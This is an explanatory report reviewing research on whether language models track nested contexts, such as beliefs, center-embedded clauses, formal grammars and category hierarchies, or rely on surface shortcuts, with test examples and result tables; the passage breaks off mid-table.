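# Do language models understand context or only match patterns? Evidence from nested contexts and framing

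## What the question means and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which have become good enough at conversation, exams and programming that people argue about how they do it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes one camp that credits the models with something like human linguistic and cognitive ability, and another that attributes their performance to memorization and shallow pattern matching. Part of this argument can be tested if "understanding context" means keeping track of which context is nested inside which, and giving the same answer when only the wording differs.

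*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) builds its experiments around an example: "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The correct answer is blue when the question is what color Anna thinks the cup is, and red when the question is what color it is. A system that tracks the structure of the statement keeps both colors, one as Anna's belief and one as the cup's real color, and the question determines which it gives as the answer.

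Simpler rules can get some or all of this right. One rule is to repeat the last color in the text. It gives "red" both times, which is wrong for Anna but right for the cup, so a test that asked only about the cup would not reveal the error. Another rule is to match keywords by returning the color after "believes" for a question about Anna and the color after "in reality" for a question about the cup. This rule answers both questions correctly. Both rules are shortcuts, meaning surface regularities that give the right answer on the usual items but the wrong one, or none, when someone alters the item. Pattern matching here means answering from such regularities rather than from the structure that makes the answer right.

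Altered items separate the three strategies. Each cell below gives the answer about Anna, then the answer about the cup.

| Text | Repeat the last color | Match keywords | Track the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red. | red, red | blue, red | blue, red |
| In reality the cup is red; Anna believes it is blue. | blue, blue | blue, red | blue, red |
| Ben painted the cup blue while Anna watched, then red after Anna had left. | red, red | no match | blue, red |

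Reversing the clauses is enough to make the first rule fail. The keyword rule still works after the reversal and fails only on a story that never mentions a belief. In one of their tests, Steele and colleagues had two characters each paint an object while a third saw only one of them do it, and asked what the third character thinks. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), got 87 percent right overall, but it scored 28 points higher when the right color came last.

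### How a language model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can link "it" to "class". The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

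The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that the network can take in at once. A long window lets the same input include a belief stated on page 2 and a question asked on page 90, but it does not by itself help the network distinguish the color Anna believes, blue, from the actual color, red.

Developers first train the network to predict tokens in an enormous collection of text and code, adjusting its parameters to reduce errors. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of texts to adapt it to instructions and conversation. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps become part of the input, so later computation can build on them. *Anthropocentric bias in language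 model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that the standard architecture cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass, so writing out steps can help a model solve problems it otherwise could not.

We can't infer that a language model only predicts text from the fact that its training rewards prediction. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Tracking who believes what, for example, is one way to predict the next word well. The more careful version of the pattern-matching charge is that models succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail on cases further from them. Researchers can test this by altering items so that they are less like the training examples.

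### Three forms of nesting

Nesting means placing one structure inside another of the same kind. In the sentence "The keys that the guard whom the visitors distrust carries are heavy," one clause interrupts the main sentence and a second clause interrupts the first. The verb "are" has to agree with "keys" even though both clauses separate them.

An embedded context is a part of a text in which things can be true that are not true outside it. For example, a flower can be purple in a portrait and red in the garden. Anna's belief is also an embedded context, and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses a longer list that includes paintings, dreams, films, the past, hypotheticals and reported speech. Embedded contexts can also nest, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) explains how psychologists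 count the levels for beliefs. "What does Anna think?" is a first-order question, and "What does Anna think Ben thinks?" is second-order.

Categories also nest. For example, robins are birds, and birds are animals. Containment is the relation between a category and anything that falls under it, either a narrower category (robins) or a single instance (the robin on the fence).

These forms differ in what a reader can infer across the boundary. A category's properties pass down to everything in it, so if all birds have feathers, then robins do, and so does the robin on the fence. A belief supports almost no inferences about the world outside it. If Anna believes the cup is blue, the cup may still be another color. A reader can't even assume that two names for the same thing are interchangeable inside a belief. If Anna believes the neighbor is a spy, and the neighbor is the mayor, it does not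 follow that Anna believes the mayor is a spy. Partly for such reasons, formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning with logic, treats beliefs, hypotheticals and tenses separately. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier treated them all as one operation, the opening of a "mental space". If formal semantics better describes how a model works, the model's success with paintings is weak evidence that it can handle beliefs.

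### Embedded contexts and framing effects

Researchers use the word "frame" for two unrelated things. Steele and colleagues use it for the perspective under which a value holds (reality or Anna's belief). Psychologists speak of a framing effect when wording changes an answer while the facts and options stay the same, as when people prefer an operation described as "90 percent survive" to one described as "10 percent die". In this report, "framing effect" has only the psychologists' meaning, and Anna's belief is an embedded context.

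The answer should change when the structure changes, but not when only the wording does. Swapping the colors in the Anna example should flip both answers. Replacing the keys with a single key should change the verb to "is", and replacing the robin with a bat should remove the feathers from the answer.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned these two demands into a testing method. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test makes one that should shift it in a known direction. On tweets to airlines, one commercial sentiment program changed its rating in 20.8 percent of cases when the testers swapped one place name for another. It also rated 34.6 percent of messages as noticeably more positive when they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." Those programs are long out of date, but both kinds of test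 are still needed because a system that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test.

Deciding which edits change the meaning takes some care. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) points out that the size of an edit does not determine whether the meaning has changed. Replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" in a question about the hunting behavior of cats changes only one word but makes it a different request. In the Anna example, replacing "believes" with "thinks" should change nothing, but replacing it with "knows" makes the sentence contradict itself, since nobody can know that a red cup is blue.

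An average score can hide inconsistent answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) let a model choose from reworded versions of multiple-choice options as well as the originals. In English, 102 answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. The total number of correct answers fell by only 47, although the model changed its answer on 251 questions whose content was the same.

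### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest test is to ask the model a direct question. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) started from a story that GPT-3.5 handled correctly, in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" and Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label. Asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" 95 percent, and when the story stated that Sam could not read, it gave 98 percent. To show why a few such failures might outweigh many successes, Ullman compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261. The machine's average is excellent, but the one failure suggests that it never learned to multiply.

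Later models have closed most of this gap. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, in case the published ones had entered the training data, and GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 passed most of them. They still failed almost all stories of two types. In one, someone moves an object between see-through containers; in the other, the object sits on a container rather than in it. In both types, a character who returns would see the object. Claude's reasoning summary for one of these stories described it as a classic false-belief task and reached the textbook answer, which was wrong.

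A failed test does not by itself show why a model failed. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often miss the everyday inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it, which is a different defect from confusing belief with reality. Passing a test is also ambiguous, because a model may not have reached its answers the way people do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine an engineer who hears that animals pass the mirror test by touching a red dot on their own forehead, and who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red. The robot passes the test simply by responding to red. They think much of the dispute comes from confusing whether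 a model matches people's answers with whether it computes them the way people do.

Direct questions are also limited because a model may state a fact but not use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can and walks to the cashier. GPT-5 was right 98.5 percent of the time about whether characters like Mary know about the problem. It scored 64.4 percent on what they would do next and 40.0 percent on whether their action was reasonable, where guessing gives 50 percent.

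Free behavior, meaning what a model does when it hasn't been asked about the point at issue, avoids this problem but is hard to score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their open-ended answers and found almost no relation. On one trait close to helpfulness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same samples (1 would be a perfect correlation).

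A minimal pair is two items that differ in a single feature, so any difference in the response must come from that feature. Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns instead of asking it a question. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows the grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is", while one that matches the verb to the nearest noun should give "is" the higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf report work by Hu and Frank in which comparing such probabilities often revealed more grammatical sensitivity than asking the model which of two sentences was better. The method shows that a model is sensitive to a difference, but not what produces that sensitivity. It also requires access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

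To study how a model produces its answers, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to test whether a piece of information can be recovered from the model's internal activity. But the probe might learn the task by itself. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin checked for this after training a language model on programs for a simulated robot. He changed the meanings of the commands to see whether the probe would adapt. It did not, which suggests that the information about the robot's position came from the model and not from the probe.

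The other worry is that a probe may find information the model doesn't use. In one Qwen model, a probe identified with perfect accuracy whether a color word was in the belief clause or the reality clause. Yet when Steele and colleagues altered the stored color at that position, the answers about belief and reality changed together. The model selects between the two elsewhere in the network.

They learned this from causal interventions, which change part of the model's internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, researchers run the model on an item whose answer is red, copy one small slice of its internal state into a run whose answer is blue, and check whether "blue" becomes "red". If it does, that slice affects the answer. This is the strongest of the five kinds of evidence that a model uses a piece of information, but it requires an open-weight model,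 one whose parameters are public. A flexible enough search can also find a slice that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it to produce the answer. For that reason, Steele and colleagues compare their slices with random ones. They also list their small set of template sentences as a limitation.

### Competence and performance

A system's competence is what it is able to do, which can differ from its performance on a given test under given conditions. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the difference with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of nerves.

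Language models can pass a test by copying, and they can fail one despite having the ability it is meant to measure. Steele and colleagues told models that Ben thinks the cup is blue and that Anna knows it is really red, then asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A three-billion-parameter model scored 94 percent when the text mentioned only one color, so that copying was enough, but 28 percent when it mentioned both. The base version of the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 9 percent, compared with 94 percent for the fine-tuned 7B version. The base model reached about 99 percent when the prompt took it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, without giving any rule for choosing the answer, so its low score was not due to an inability to combine the two steps.

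Some researchers tie the distinction between competence and performance to the method of measurement. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes measuring competence by the probabilities a model assigns to sentences and performance by its prompted answers. *XCOMPS* (2025) treats probing as a direct measure of competence. That is hard to accept because a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the behavior under study, as with the idle information in the Qwen model.

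There is also a risk of excusing every failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single test result can neither establish nor disprove a capacity. It is hard to decide how much help a tester can give before a correct answer reflects the help rather than the model's ability. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried giving help on the stories about Mary and others like them. Llama-3.1-8B recognized what the characters knew 99.4 percent of the time but correctly predicted their behavior only 28.9 percent of the time. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behavior to 63.2 percent.

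Saxena and colleagues argue that recovery shows the ordinary test understated what the model could achieve, but not that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. They also argue that errors that persist do not prove a built-in limit. Their own results support this caution. When they replaced the reminder with an answered example, accuracy in predicting behavior rose to 66.0 percent, but accuracy in judging whether the behavior was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. If the example had released a single hidden ability to apply beliefs, both should have risen.

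## Clauses inside clauses: parsing nested sentences

In a center-embedded sentence, one clause interrupts another, and the outer clause's verb comes only after the inner clause ends. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" contains one interruption, and a writer can add more.

| Depth | Sentence | Nouns waiting for a verb at the deepest point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cat meowed. | cat |
| 1 | The cat that the dog chased meowed. | cat, dog |
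| 2 | The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed. | cat, dog, boy |
| 3 | The cat that the dog that the boy that the girl knew saw chased meowed. | cat, dog, boy, girl |

The verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns. In the last sentence, the girl knew, the boy saw, the dog chased and the cat meowed, so a reader has to remember all four nouns, in order, until their verbs appear. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) compares this to balanced brackets, where the last bracket to open is the first to close.

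Length alone doesn't make these sentences hard. "The girl knew the boy that saw the dog that chased the cat that meowed" describes the same events, but the reader can finish with each noun before reaching the next. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) uses pairs like this, with the same words in a different order, to study the load on a reader's memory.

English grammar sets no limit on how deeply clauses can be nested, but people have great difficulty beyond one level, as Hardt (2025) notes in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*. Deeply nested sentences are also rare in writing, so a language model is unlikely to have memorized them. However, a model could still guess their meaning without working out the grammar, for example by using the words "dog", "cat" and "chased" to guess who chased whom.

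### CenterBench

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test built to detect this shortcut. It has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth from 1 to 6. The implausible ones give each character a verb that belongs to the next character, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." This has the same syntax as the cat sentence, but answering from general knowledge gives the wrong answers, since waiters seat people and mailmen deliver mail. A system that relied only on structure should do equally well on both kinds.

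There are six questions about every character, which makes 9,720 in all. These are the six types for "The dog that the mailman startled barked":

| Difficulty | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | What did the dog do? | barked |
| Easy | Who startled the dog? | the mailman |
| Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 |
| Medium | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked |
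| Hard | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog |
| Hard | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked |

Madhusudan and colleagues tested three models from 2025, first without reasoning mode. Accuracy fell from about 80 percent at depth 1 to between 24 and 52 percent at depth 6. The models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences at depths 1 and 2. From depth 3 they did better on the plausible ones, and by depth 6 the average gap was more than 9 percentage points. The gap was much larger on the easy questions. Each cell below gives the percentage of those questions answered correctly, first for plausible sentences and then for implausible ones.

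| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 6, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.2 / 95.4 | 84.1 / 66.9 | 80.9 / 43.0 | 94.6 / 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2 / 98.3 | 81.7 / 54.2 | 54.6 / 32.7 | 79.1 / 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (R1 for reasoning) | 99.6 / 95.3 | 68.4 / 48.9 | 45.6 / 20.1 | 89.5 / 68.8 |

Between depth 1 and depth 6, Claude's score fell 18 points on the plausible sentences and 52 on the implausible ones. This suggests that Claude increasingly lost track of who did what, but could often still get the plausible sentences right by relying on familiar pairings.

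Madhusudan and colleagues also report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude across all depths and question types. This is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which Claude's gap gets that large only on easy questions at depth 4 and beyond, and never exceeds 5 points on medium questions.

The gap also depended on the type of question. Averaged over the three models, it was 27.6 points for "What did X do?" and 15.1 for "Who did this to X?", but only 1.8 for questions like "What did the entity that was startled do?" That last type requires a model to identify a character from one verb and then find the character's own verb. If models generally filled in familiar pairings, a gap should appear there too.

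Some of the gap may come from vocabulary rather than plausibility, because the two sets of sentences share their syntax but use different words. The implausible sentences use verbs such as "lane-split past" and "blared the siren at", and when several appear in a row, it is hard to see where one ends and the next begins. This problem would also grow with depth. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they disrupted familiar word combinations along with plausibility, but they regard those combinations as part of what makes a sentence plausible.

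The gap reversed on questions about consequences, where models scored 20.4 percent on implausible sentences and 14.8 percent on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that familiar associations led the models away from the actual chain of events. But the scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. In every sentence the correct answer for one character is "none", so a program that always answered "none" would score about 22 percent, higher than the models on either set.

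Reasoning mode helped all three models, and it helped Claude most evenly. At depth 6, Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences on easy questions shrank from 38 points to under 3, and its accuracy on hard questions rose from 18.0 to 58.8 percent for plausible sentences and from 15.6 to 60.8 percent for implausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek still had gaps of 10 and 21 points on the easy questions.

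The written reasoning sometimes shows a model taking the shortcut. In one depth-4 sentence, a police officer photographs a teacher, the teacher reads a mailman his rights, and the mailman lectures a waiter. Gemini's reasoning had the police officer reading the teacher her rights and the teacher lecturing the mailman, which matched each action to the person who would usually do it. Asked who read the mailman his rights, Gemini found nobody and gave no answer. Claude worked through the sentence's structure and answered correctly.

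Reasoning mode also lowered some scores. At depth 1, Claude's accuracy on medium questions about implausible sentences fell from 95.0 to 82.5 percent. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute errors in counting entities to overthinking. Their example is "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The correct count in the answer key is three, but the models answered four because they included the case. Four is defensible, so some of these errors may be due to the key.

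For comparison, 24 volunteers answered questions about eight sentences, with three people per sentence. On plausible sentences, they got 83 percent right at depth 1, 67 at depth 2, 39 at depth 3 and 72 at depth 4. Plausibility helped them at depths 2 and 4 and hurt them at depth 3. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this irregular pattern with the models' widening gap, but they used only one sentence of each kind per depth, so it may reflect which sentences they chose.

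### When grammatical shape stands in for the topic

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite shortcut, in which a model relies on the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence and neglects what the words mean. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most training questions with this sequence are about countries, a model can learn to answer with a country whatever the question means.

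To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open-weight models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence shape. For example, one template linked a place to its country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They then changed the words of the template, or put the fact into a template that belonged to another kind of fact. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got these percentages right:

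| Change to the wording | Template for this kind of fact | Template for another kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new shape | 84 | 50 |

The model did as well with antonyms, which change the meaning, as with synonyms, which keep it, but its accuracy fell by more than a third in another template. Remembering pairs such as Paris and France could explain the first result, but it should also have helped in the other template.

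The shape alone was not enough, because random words reduced accuracy to 13 percent. In the controlled test, the instruction-tuned models correctly answered only 13 to 24 percent of nonsense prompts in the familiar template, although Zewe, reporting on the study for MIT News, wrote that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. In the study's best-known example, a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

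Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in existing models. When they replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets correctly 69 percent of the time with familiar templates and 36 percent with unfamiliar ones. But they did not know which templates were in GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with it. This selection alone would produce some drop, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close variant. They did not test reasoning models. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence, but it shows only that models learn this shortcut when the training data makes it available, not how often ordinary training data does so.

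### Comparing models with people

The claim that people handle nested sentences better than models rests partly on earlier tests of verb agreement. In "The keys that the guard near the cabinets carries are heavy", the verb "carries" has to agree with "guard", although "cabinets" is right next to it. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a 2022 study of five versions of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, another early model. The models were almost perfect when the inner verb came right after its noun, but worse than chance when a three-word phrase like "near the cabinets" came between them. People generally did better on such sentences.

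In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) objected that people and models had been tested under unequal conditions. The people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had received only the beginning of each test sentence. Models learn from internet text, which includes jokes and hurried forum comments, so a test item alone doesn't indicate that the continuation should be grammatical.

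To test the models under conditions more like those people had, Lampinen put a few correct sentences before each test item, using different vocabulary from the test. Without these examples, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With two short nested examples, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight examples, its error rate was below 10 percent in every condition. A model one-tenth the size also did better than people. When Lampinen nested the test sentences one level deeper, Chinchilla made more errors, but still fewer than people had made on the shallower ones.

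Lampinen concludes that the examples mostly established what kind of text to expect. They do not seem to have worked mainly by teaching Chinchilla to handle nesting, because eight sentences without nested clauses still brought its error rate well below people's.

Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people did not clearly do better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after practice. Only 55 people completed the experiment, and each saw the hardest type five times, which is too little data to show whether they improved. The comparison between people and models is still not exact, because the people looked for errors in Italian sentences while the models chose between two English verbs.

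This objection applies less to the main result of CenterBench, which compares each model with itself. Still, Madhusudan and colleagues gave the models rules for formatting their answers but no solved examples. Hardt gave GPT-4 five examples, and it remained highly accurate at depths 3 and 4, so examples might have reduced the fall in accuracy with depth on CenterBench. Hardt did not vary how plausible the sentences were, so we can't tell from that result whether examples would also close the gap between plausible and implausible ones.

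### Nesting without familiar words

Researchers can rule out familiar pairings by using invented symbols. A context-free grammar is a list of rules for replacing one symbol with others. For example, S may become A B, and A may become C D. A string belongs to the grammar if some series of replacements leads from S to that string. These grammars can produce structures nested to any depth, including balanced brackets and center-embedded clauses.

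In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols. They gave eight models from 2025 a grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols in the prompt and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, with 70.4 percent, while GPT-4.1 got 53.9 percent and guessing would give 50 percent. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all eight were close to chance with the largest grammars.

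The models often used a sound method on short strings. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, tried each way of splitting a five-symbol string, checked the parts against the rules and found a complete derivation. As strings got longer, the GPT-4.1 models increasingly guessed from irrelevant features such as the string's length. One model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that was not in the grammar.

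The work required by the standard parsing method grows with the cube of the string's length. The models' written reasoning, however, was longest for strings of 4 to 12 symbols, depending on the model, and became shorter for longer strings. At its longest, it used around a tenth of the output the settings allowed, so the output limit does not explain why it stopped growing. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". OpenAI does not publish o3's full reasoning, so they infer its switch to guessing from the number of tokens it used.

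These results suggest that the models can apply a correct method but stop when it becomes laborious. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports a related test in which o3 scored only 25 percent on context-sensitive languages, which can require dependencies that simple nesting does not, such as keeping three counts equal. The paper attributes the low score to a lack of the mechanisms needed to apply such rules, but a model that had those mechanisms and stopped early would also score badly.

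*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tested the somewhat newer models GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks used commands in invented grammars, with meaningless keywords and nesting ten levels deep. Models did best at following the grammar, less well at producing the required behavior, and worst at preserving the meaning. When GPT-5-mini translated instructions into code, it scored high on grammar but only about 9 percent on one measure of meaning. A model can therefore produce correctly nested output without keeping track of what the nesting means. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

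### Finding the person a nested phrase refers to

"Amber's parent's friend" is also nested, but a reader can resolve it in steps by finding Amber's parent and then that person's friend. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested five models on such phrases using the Personal Relation Task. The models received a list of who was whose friend, enemy, parent or child among six people. For some questions they had to name the person, here Felicia, and for others they had to give the structure of the phrase, written as friend(parent(amber)). In half the items, arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations, so the structure became x(k(h)).

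The models were right 95.0 percent of the time when they wrote the structure and 79.8 percent when they had to find the person. The 32 human participants did better on the person (82.8 percent) than on the structure (71.1 percent). The models' overall accuracy fell from 93.0 percent for phrases with two relations, the only kind the human participants saw, to 82.4 percent for phrases with five. Changing the wording to "the friend of the parent of Amber" had no consistent effect on the models' results.

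The contrast between people and models depends heavily on the arbitrary letters. With ordinary names and relations, people identified the structure correctly 89 percent of the time and the person 84 percent of the time. With letters, their accuracy on the structure dropped to 53 percent. They apparently struggled with the notation, because reliably finding Amber's parent's friend requires working out how the phrase fits together. The models had an easy task when they wrote the structure in English, since they only had to reorder the words and add brackets. They did worst, at 66.1 percent, when they had to find the person using a list with letters.

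Evelo and colleagues suggest that models are weaker at finding the person because they learn from text and have no direct experience of the things words refer to. One pair of models is evidence against this explanation. Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.8 percent overall, and a version that DeepSeek had trained further to reason scored 91.5 percent, with a smaller difference between the two tasks. The further training gave the model more text but no experience of people or objects. Evelo and colleagues accept that the weakness looks fixable, though their evidence is only this one pair. Finding the person takes several look-ups in a row, and writing out intermediate steps helps with such problems.

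## Concepts, the categories they contain and the instances that fall under them

A model that resolves "Amber's parent's friend" gets every relation it needs from the prompt, but it learns most facts about categories in training, since a prompt seldom states that a robin is a bird. Psychologists use the term "property inheritance" for inferring the properties of a category's members from those of the category. Real properties are a poor test of this inference, because a model that answers that robins hatch from eggs may have read that during training.

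### Testing inheritance with invented words

To keep models from answering from memory, researchers invent an animal or a property. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) gave 22 language models pairs of texts and checked which text in each pair made a property, such as "can fly", a more probable continuation. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Test | "can fly" should be more probable after | "can fly" should be less probable after | Average accuracy (%) |
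|---|---|---|---|
| Known animals | A robin | An ostrich | 67.1 |
| Invented animal | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug | A wug is an ostrich. Therefore, a wug | 68.9 |
| Distractor first | A dax is an ostrich. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug | The same text, ending "a dax" | 59.2 |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is an ostrich. Therefore, a wug | The same text, ending "a dax" | 47.2 |

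The models did about as well with an invented animal, the wug, as with known ones, so they were not simply recalling phrases like "a robin can fly". But they also chose correctly for the wug in 41.3 percent of the cases in which they had chosen wrongly for the known animals. A model that assigns a higher probability to "an ostrich can fly" than to "a robin can fly" has no correct fact to apply to the wug, so it must have reached some of its correct answers another way.

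GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, scored about 24 percent when the text introduced a second invented animal in between as a distractor, even on properties it had assigned correctly to the known animals. A score that far below chance means it usually gave the property to the animal introduced last, a shortcut much like repeating the last color in the story about Anna's cup. Among models of this type, the larger ones did worse. On a smaller set of these items, every version of GPT-3 that Misra and colleagues tried also scored below chance.

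These models are now several generations old. Misra and colleagues gave them no solved examples and acknowledge that Lampinen's objection to the tests of nested clauses applies here too. They also did not test whether the distractor would mislead people.

### Category or similarity

A model could pass an inheritance test without using the category. Robins resemble the typical bird, so a model could correctly extend a property from birds to robins based on similarity alone. People also rely partly on similarity. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

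Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether models extend a property from a category to a thing because the thing belongs to the category or because it is similar to it. They asked four open-weight models questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are daxable. Half of their 4,032 pairs matched a category with a member, and half matched it with a nonmember, which was sometimes very similar to the category and sometimes not. On one similarity measure, based on experiments in which people picked the odd one out of three things, a bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than a penguin is (0.82). A model that relies on category membership should answer yes for penguins and no for bees, while one that relies on similarity should be more likely to answer yes for bees than for penguins.

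With pairs chosen by this measure, the models gave the answer that fits the category 79 to 85 percent of the time. On average they favored "yes" for members, including the less similar ones, and usually favored "no" for nonmembers, though Llama 3 leaned toward "yes" for similar nonmembers. The probability of "yes" also correlated with similarity, with coefficients from 0.59 to 0.68. When the question asked about a different property from the one in the premise, the models answered "no" 83 to 98 percent of the time, so they were not just agreeing whenever the two nouns were related.

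Some of this sensitivity to similarity is reasonable. "Birds are daxable" does not mean that all birds are, just as "birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. Someone who hears that birds are daxable therefore has good reason to be surer about robins than about penguins, and a clean test of category inclusion would have to use "all birds". This does not justify the result for bees, which aren't birds. Sloman's experiments did not include nonmembers, so they don't show whether people make the same mistake.

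Rodriguez and colleagues then searched the models' internal activity for a subspace, a small set of directions, that encodes the answer to "Is this a kind of that?" They copied its contents from a run with a related pair into a run with an unrelated one. If the subspace encodes category membership, the model's answer should change from "no" to "yes". In the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, interventions of this kind had the predicted effect 85 percent of the time on a balanced set of pairs. The figure fell to 67 percent on pairs where category and similarity disagree, such as penguins and bees. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle category membership with similarity. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models already make many of their errors on such pairs without intervention.

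### The geometry of "animal", "bird" and "robin"

Categories also leave a trace in the way a model stores words. After its last layer, a model has a list of numbers that represents the text so far, λ(x), and a fixed list for every token in its vocabulary, γ(y). Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product, written λ(x) · γ(y). The higher the dot product, the more probable the token:

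P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Mathematicians treat lists of numbers as vectors, or arrows in a space with many dimensions. Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, when their dot product is zero.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) ask what properties a vector for the concept "animal" should have. Adding it to the context vector λ(x) should make animal words more probable without favoring birds over mammals or robins over owls, so every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. After a suitable shift of the word vectors, words for other things have a dot product of zero with it. They choose the animal vector's length so that its dot product with each animal word equals its squared length.

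A toy vocabulary shows what follows. Suppose it contains four animal words whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, so that each word gets its own column. These concept vectors meet all the conditions:

| Vector | robin | owl | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| bird | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| robin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird − animal | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| robin − bird | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |

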